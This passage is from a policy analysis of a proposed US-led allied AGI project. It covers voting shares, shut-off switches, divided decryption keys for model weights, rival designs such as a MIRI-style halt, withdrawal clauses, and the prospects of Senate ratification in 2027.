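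If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52 per cent and needs another 14.67 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight allied founders have 15 per cent between them, which brings the nine founders to 67 per cent, barely more than two thirds. If the allies held equal shares and one of them refused, the remaining founders would have about 65.1 per cent and would need votes from other countries. Four allied founders could block any major decision, whatever the vote, because only five founders would then agree to it. But everyone outside the United States has at most 48 per cent, too little to pass even an ordinary decision against it.

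Shares that carry no vote change the sum, if the two-thirds test counts only voting shares.

| Who holds voting shares | US share of votes | US and all other founders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every shareholder | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Companies own half of the 23% for sale | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Companies own all of the 23% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders only | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself at the start, before anyone had bought the shares for sale, and also once companies owned 22 of the 23 percentage points. Only the six-founder rule would restrain it at those times, but the draft treaty text omits that rule, so the United States could make even major decisions alone.

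The list of major decisions also favours the United States because it omits starting, expanding or pausing a training run, and changing the 10²⁷ limit. Allies could block the deployment of a finished model, but they could not vote to slow its development. They would have more influence if the project adopted the safety policy that the draft calls for, which needs two thirds of the votes.

The default on membership, however, works against the United States, because any country willing to invest and follow the rules can join unless a major decision excludes it. If China applied, the United States would need five allies to join it in keeping China out. A country that bought all 23 per cent would have more votes than the eight allied founders combined.

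### Shut-off switches and divided keys

The plan uses physical safeguards as well as votes to hold the United States to the agreement. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them after building AGI.

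If one government could use a switch to destroy the chips without the others' agreement, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than its votes provide, because it could stop training as well as deployment. The paper concedes in a footnote that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this", and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

The project would also encrypt the model weights, if that proved technically feasible, so that only six founders acting together could decrypt them. The author suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method that hides a secret number *s*, such as a decryption key, in a random curve:

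f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal *s*, its value at x = 0, while five points reveal nothing about *s*.

The United States could not decrypt the weights alone, but six allies could decrypt them without it. They would also have data centres on their own territory where they might run the model. A designer could prevent this by requiring the American part of the key for any decryption. Dividing the key also protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and a computer must decrypt them to run the model.

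The draft treaty text omits the switches and the divided key. These and the six-founder rule are the allies' strongest protections against the United States, so the text alone would bind Washington much less than the full plan would.

### The kinds of constraint

The full plan contains all five kinds of limit on national discretion.

| Kind of limit | Terms in the plan |
|---|---|
| Duty to act | Cut off AI-related trade with countries not in good standing |
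| Ban or ceiling | No training above 10²⁷ operations without approval, and no use of AI against other countries' sovereignty |
| Inspection | Oversight of large training runs outside the project |
| Decisions by an outside body | Allied consent for major decisions and for decrypting weights, with allied access to shut-off switches |
| Duty to share money or technology | Invest in proportion to a 52 per cent share of the project, place half the computing power abroad, and let the project own the models |

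The American position resembles the veto in the UN Security Council, because the other members cannot pass a decision against the United States. When the Security Council deadlocks, the United States can still act alone or with allies. But if the founders of an AGI project could not agree to deploy a model, the United States would have to leave it unused, and the treaty would also stop American companies from training a replacement without approval. The need for allied consent would therefore constrain the United States more than the 52 per cent share suggests.

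### Why each side might agree

The author thinks the United States would largely control a near-monopoly on AGI. Allies would contribute money and researchers, and could guarantee American access to scarce chips and the machines that make them. American researchers who distrusted a purely national project might also be more willing to join this one and accept its strict security.

Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project. The author suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington, to strengthen their bargaining position.

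The allies' role in the chip supply chain is a better argument than their money, since the other founders would pay less than a third of the American contribution. But the allies' threats are less credible than their importance to chip production suggests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, and doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection.

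Without a compact, the allies may have no say over an American AGI. Membership would bring them profits, access to advanced chips and some influence. In the author's worst case, countries left outside would lose all real power.

How much each side would concede depends on what leaders expect from AI. If American leaders thought AI would matter about as much as electricity, sharing the cost would be one of the main attractions of an agreement. If they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they would accept larger costs, and allies might make more extreme threats. The author thinks an agreement is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity.

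In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Such a coalition could set common standards without giving allies a vote on how the United States builds AGI.

### Two other designs

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, based on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The American government would make the decisions. It would consult the allies, who would contribute money and resources but have no formal votes. Belfield considered several voting systems and thought they risked deadlock or letting others outvote the United States.

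The partnership's data centres would be in the United States, under American security. The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow if the pilot succeeded. Private companies could legally continue training frontier models, but manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership.

The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave and take their contributions with them. That would give Washington a reason to listen, but it would protect the allies much less than a binding vote, and least of all once the United States had received what it needed. Even so, Belfield ranks an allied project as less feasible than a private or a purely national one.

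*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. That ban would have prohibited GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whose training Belfield puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Forethought's limit would allow a run 50 times that size.

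The halt would also restrict research and place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under international monitoring. The United States and China could each veto the governing council's decisions, including surprise inspections. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both countries' inspectors, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's run.

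| | Forethought | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build AGI with allies | Train frontier models with allies | Halt work towards superintelligence |
| Who decides | Weighted votes, with 52% for the US | The US, after consulting allies | The US and China, each with a veto |
| Private frontier training | Needs approval above 10²⁷ operations | Legal, but short of the newest chips | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
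| Data centres | Half in the US, half in allied countries | In the US | Monitored sites in each country |

The halt would require far more restraint than Forethought's plan, but it creates no joint project and gives other countries no right to American models. In this respect it is closer to an arms control treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt.

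All these designs need ways to check what chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals, including Belfield's, rely on tools such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and that these tools are not yet good enough for governments to use.

### How a country could leave

Forethought's draft treaty is an interim agreement, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as quoted in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and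 unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions.

Finke studies agreements that cap the computing power used for training and recommends a term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

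The notice period is based on how fast a competitor could catch up. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a frontier training run, and notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to construct. Members would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

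Scher and colleagues propose making withdrawal much harder. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or military force. These terms protect the remaining members by depriving a departing country of the means to do what the agreement prohibits, but they also make joining a much larger commitment.

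Adding Finke's four-month withdrawal clause to Forethought's plan would let the United States leave legally, but the physical safeguards would remain. The United States could not decrypt the weights without five other founders, who could also shut down data centres on American soil. The draft does not specify who would keep the models, the chips or the invested money after a member left. American negotiators would need to settle this before signing, because a right to withdraw would be of little use if the United States had to give up AGI to exercise it.

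## Whether an allied AGI compact could win consent

The Senate would almost certainly reject Forethought's compact as drafted. Three of its terms have little or no precedent: foreign-controlled switches over American data centres, model weights that the United States could not unlock alone, and a ban on American companies training the largest models outside the project. Negotiators could rewrite all three, but each change would remove some of the protection that gives allies a reason to join.

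### The conditions applied to the compact

| Condition | The compact as drafted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American veto over joint decisions | Allies cannot outvote the United States but can stop it deploying a model | Redrafting could meet it |
| No foreign control over American defence | Allies could shut down data centres and withhold the key | No precedent |
| High cost of refusing | The United States would keep its companies and models | Redrafting could meet it if allies tied chip supplies to membership |
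| Limits on rivals | China could train freely, though members would cut off AI trade with it | Partly met |
| Military endorsement | Commanders would need allied votes to use a new model | Redrafting could meet it with a military exemption |
| Industry endorsement | The companies that build AGI gain, and their competitors need permission to train | Redrafting could partly meet it |
| Concessions for doubtful senators | At least $520 billion of American spending | Met, if most of it goes to American sites |
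| Visible threat | Competition with China | Met, though it is also an argument against sharing |
| A way out | No withdrawal clause | Redrafting could meet it |

How much the United States stood to lose by refusing a treaty separated past successes from failures better than most other conditions, and it would lose little by refusing the compact. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could make refusal more damaging by supplying chip-making equipment only to a joint project. That threat could backfire. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), by two national security writers, urges Washington to deny China advanced chips and to put "focused pressure" on allies to help. Senators who share that view would probably respond to an allied threat by putting pressure on the allies.

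Military leaders backed the chemical weapons ban and New START, neither of which took away a weapon they planned to keep. They do plan to use AI, so they may oppose giving allies a vote on how they use it. Exempting American military uses from that vote might win their support, but allies would then have no control over the uses they have most reason to fear.

The American contribution could win votes as well as lose them. It would be about six times the size of the nuclear programme that Barack Obama promised in order to win votes for New START. If a $1 trillion project split its costs evenly between American and foreign sites, it would spend $500 billion in America, and negotiators could promise to spend all but $20 billion of the American contribution there. Senators whose states gained data centres would have a reason to vote yes, as Tennessee's Republican senators did in 2010.

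### Switches on American soil

The full plan gives the leaders of eight foreign governments access to switches that could shut down data centres in the United States. The nearest precedent is the INF Treaty. For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). So senators have accepted a long foreign presence at a sensitive American factory. But the Soviet inspectors could only watch, and the Soviet Union had accepted the same intrusion. No agreement examined here let a foreign government shut down an American facility.

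The Senate has not yet agreed even to make AI companies install their own kill switches. On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the rule might reach search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. One objection defeats such a request, so this does not show that most senators opposed the bill. But even Kennedy, who wants a switch, would leave it with the companies rather than the federal government, and giving one to New Zealand would be a much larger step.

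Senators would also worry about theft, because every additional switch gives a hostile government another target. An enemy that stole a switch could disable American computing power at the start of a war.

Forethought's milder version, in which each country can destroy only the chips on its own territory, would address most of these objections. The allies could still cut the project's computing power by up to half. But the United States could seize the rest and carry on, which the switches were meant to prevent.

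### The divided key

Senators would object that the United States needs five allies to use a model it has largely paid for, and that six allies could decrypt the model without the United States.

Requiring an American part of the key would answer the second objection. The project could split the key *s* into two random-looking parts:

s = u + v

The United States would hold *u*, and the eight allies would share *v* so that any *k* of them could recover it. Decrypting the weights would then require both the United States and at least *k* allies. Setting *k* at 5 keeps the plan's original requirement for Washington. Setting it at 1 comes close to the Intelsat rule of 1964, under which the United States could pass major decisions with the support of at least one European member.

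Even *k* = 1 has no precedent in defence. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, while an AGI might plan military operations or defend American networks. Senators would probably demand that the president be able to recover the whole key in an emergency. If the president alone decided what counted as an emergency, the allies would have little protection. Tom Connally's World Court reservation left other countries in a similar position by letting the United States decide which disputes were domestic.

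### The ban on outside training

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent for limiting what American companies may train, because it also restricted private business by treaty. But it banned weapons that American companies had no legitimate market for, while the compact would restrict the main business of the leading AI companies.

Even an American limit would be contentious. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump on AI, objected to a bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The compact's limit is 100 times higher, which would spare small companies at first, but more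 of them would reach it as computing gets cheaper. The United States could then raise the limit with its own votes.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) raises the constitutional objection that an international limit on what AI systems can do might also limit speech protected by the First Amendment. It is unclear how far courts would accept this argument against a limit on training. If they did, putting the limit in a treaty would not make it valid, because international agreements cannot override the Bill of Rights.

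The most promising change would be for each government to apply the limit to its own companies. Members would promise to write the same threshold into law, and an American regulator would decide on applications from American companies. The 1998 law on chemical weapons similarly turned an international duty into American statute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has already proposed letting the federal government block risky training runs, so at least one large company accepts the principle. But the allied project would no longer check for itself that a model trained outside it could not automate AI research.

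### Inspecting AI companies and chemical plants

The Senate has already accepted international inspection of private companies, but AI companies would be harder to inspect than chemical plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons. First, sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same computer chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Second, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Third, the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that the compact's members would have to keep revising its rules.

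Secrecy is the bigger problem for senators. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a company has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are computing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that the same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a company organises its most valuable process. A chemical company can cover a machine and still let inspectors test for a banned substance, but the records that prove a data centre's compliance may be the same information that needs to stay secret.

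Chips could in principle produce cryptographic proof of how a company used them without revealing the training method. Daley thinks inspected countries should be able to verify exactly what such a system collects and discloses, but says that whether this would work against a determined state is conjecture.

Opponents can exploit uncertainty of this kind. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. He expects opponents of AI agreements to present some killer amendments as engineering requirements. A senator could easily write a detection standard for hidden training runs equivalent to Jesse Helms's one-ton standard.

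An allied compact would ease some of these fears. Daley is writing about the United States and China, whereas four of the eight allied founders already share secret intelligence with Washington. But all eight have companies that might profit from American trade secrets, and an inspector could later take a job with one of them. Senators would probably want training records to stay in the country, as they did with chemical samples, and American officials to accompany every foreign inspector. Those conditions, which have a precedent, would make inspection acceptable to more senators but less reliable.

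### What Washington has proposed and accepted

Company leaders' warnings have had only a small effect in Washington. On 15 September, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Two days earlier Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Sacks had told Amodei to "go ahead" if he wanted to slow down, since Anthropic was at the frontier, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. The same month, Sacks called the alarm "a panic" in the CBS News interview *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei asked for federal rules again in November and met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate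 AI*. Companies that ask for American rules are also not necessarily asking for foreign governments to have a vote.

Some Democrats want to go much further than the companies. On 23 September, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators sent Trump a letter urging him to seek a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI. They asked him to consider a mutual pause and wanted technical ways to verify compliance, a task they compared with Soviet arms control, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, separately pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American chips. On the same day as the letter, Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI, according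 to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

None of this amounts to support for an allied compact. A deal with China would restrain a rival in return for restraining the United States, and each country would keep its own technology. Under an allied compact, the allies' votes would mostly restrain the United States, so a senator could sincerely want a deal with China and still reject the compact. Sanders and others who want to stop superintelligence might also oppose a treaty whose purpose is to build AGI.

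Hawkish arguments against AI agreements do not apply neatly to an allied compact either. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI agreement while American courts enforce it at home, and they consider verification almost impossible. These objections are about trusting China and do not rule out working with allies on chips. But Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to move as fast as possible, and an allied vote on deployment could slow it. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, doubts the value of any AI agreement without China and adds that each new participant makes agreement harder. Both objections would apply to a nine-country compact that excluded China.

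The Trump administration has accepted only modest steps with China on AI, none of which gives China a say over what the United States builds. After a summit in Washington in September, the two countries announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 20 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American companies needed to keep their lead.

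The administration has been no more willing to commit itself to allies. On 9 November France hosted the Paris Call, a declaration promising a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Six countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026) and the declaration set no shared limits on risk. Of the compact's eight allied founders, only Canada and the Netherlands signed, so the allies would have to agree among themselves before they could bargain as a bloc.

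### The votes in January 2027

The Senate that meets in January will have 56 Democrats, counting two independents, and 44 Republicans, according to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*. If every senator votes and no Democrat defects, a treaty needs 11 Republicans, a quarter of them. The rates at which Republicans supported earlier treaties give a rough idea of how hard that is.

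| Republican support at the rate for | Share of Republicans | Republican votes in 2027 | Total with all 56 Democrats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 | 71 |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 17% | 8 | 64 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 |

A compact would therefore need more Republican support than the disabilities convention received, though it could pass with less than New START received. A popular treaty could get that much. But the compact would give foreigners a great deal of power over the United States, and the disabilities convention fell short even though it gave them none.

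The 56 Democratic votes are not certain either. Several new Democrats come from states that usually vote Republican, and each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. Democrats could strike out killer amendments on their own by simple majority, but they would still need 11 Republican votes to approve the remaining text.

All four treaties in the table came to a vote under Democratic presidents. Until January 2029, Trump decides whether to negotiate a compact and submit it to the Senate, and senators cannot make him do either. If he wanted one, he could probably win the votes of far more than 11 Republican senators, as Republican presidents usually have for arms control. His withdrawals from international organisations and his absence from the Paris Call suggest that he does not want one.

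### The ordinary-majority route

A willing president would need the votes of 11 Republican senators to approve the compact as a treaty, but only four if both houses approved it instead, because 60 votes can end a filibuster. The House should be easier, since Stevenson cites an estimate of 259 Democrats to 176 Republicans. The compact would need legislation anyway to pay for the project and regulate companies.

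Needing 60 votes instead of 67 may make little difference. Sarah Binder, a political scientist interviewed by Stevenson, said that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move so far from the Democratic starting point that it attracted a dozen or more, because few senators are centrists. If she is right, a compact that could win 60 votes might be close to winning 67.

Democrats could also change the rules so that a simple majority could end debate. In *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, Greene (2026) describes the party as divided over the idea, and Binder doubts that it will happen while Trump can veto the results. Congress could instead adopt an expedited procedure for this one agreement, as it did for the World Trade Organization, but would first have to pass a law creating it.

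An unwilling president would block this route too. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stresses that AI legislation will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which would require the same 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 more in the House. Even then, Congress could not force the president to conclude an agreement with foreign governments. Legislation therefore helps most when the president favours the compact but cannot find 67 senators. Such a president would still face the old argument that commitments on defence and arms control belong in treaties.

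### Whether AGI makes the record irrelevant

A supporter could argue that no past treaty resembles an AGI compact. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests, though it calls the idea speculative, that the first project to build superhuman AI might quickly automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from catching up. Senators who believed this would weigh a compact very differently from a treaty on seabed minerals. The Senate also usually takes years to approve a multilateral treaty, and several generations of AI could appear in that time. And private companies own the technology, so the government would be negotiating over something it does not control.

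A crisis could also change votes, as the Senate's reversal on defending other countries between 1920 and 1949 suggests. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, find that governments made 17 arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that such agreements come in short periods when rivals feel vulnerable and trust each other enough to act.

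These are good reasons not to put a number on the compact's chances, but weaker reasons to expect senators to accept its hardest terms. If the first AGI project could decide the future of the world, senators would have a stronger motive to keep control of it in American hands. Even in 1949, senators who wanted the alliance would not give up the decision whether to fight.

The Senate's consent would also depend on the kind of crisis. A serious accident with AI would strengthen the case for a halt or a deal with China. A Chinese breakthrough would make allied money and chips more attractive, but it would also make letting allies delay deployment look dangerous. The compact would have its best chance in a crisis where senators feared what their own president might do with AGI, because foreign keys would restrain him too, but that president would be the least likely to send such a treaty to the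 Senate.

Speed and private ownership make consent harder to win in some ways. Negotiators in a hurry would skip the long preparation with senators that came before the quick vote on the UN Charter. They would also have to satisfy the companies, and any company left out of the project could lobby against it.

### The version most likely to pass

The most promising compact would leave the final decisions with Washington and give allies rights to information, access and profits.

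| Subject | Version with the best chance | What allies lose |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model | Consultation, after which the United States may decide alone within 60 days | The power to stop a deployment |
| Shut-off switches | Each country controls those on its own territory | Protection if the United States seizes the American half |
| Model weights | The United States holds the key and guarantees allies use of the models | A check on secret or military use |
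| Outside training | Each government licenses its own companies | The project's check on American companies |
| Inspection | Managed access, with records kept in the host country | Independent proof of compliance |
| Duration | Five years, with a right to leave and rules for dividing the assets | Assurance that the arrangement will last |

The 60-day period is based on Intelsat's rule for deadlocked decisions. Intelsat's example also suggests that allies could keep real votes on commercial questions, such as how to divide profits or set charges. Senators might tolerate those votes, since they would not affect American defence.

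Such a compact would suit a president who wants allied money and chips and is willing to let a sceptical Republican senator rewrite parts of the text. Ordinary legislation would probably be easier than a treaty, because little of the agreement would limit American forces. The compact would look more like Belfield's proposed partnership, with formal consultation and a guaranteed share of the gains added, than like Forethought's plan.

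The allies would still gain access to an American AGI and some warning of how the United States meant to use it. But they would have given up the binding say over AGI that they had sought a treaty to get, and they would still be contributing at least $150 billion if the project were the expected size. Their best remaining protection would be the chip-making equipment they had not yet delivered, so they should promise it in stages and reserve the right to stop deliveries if the United States broke its word.
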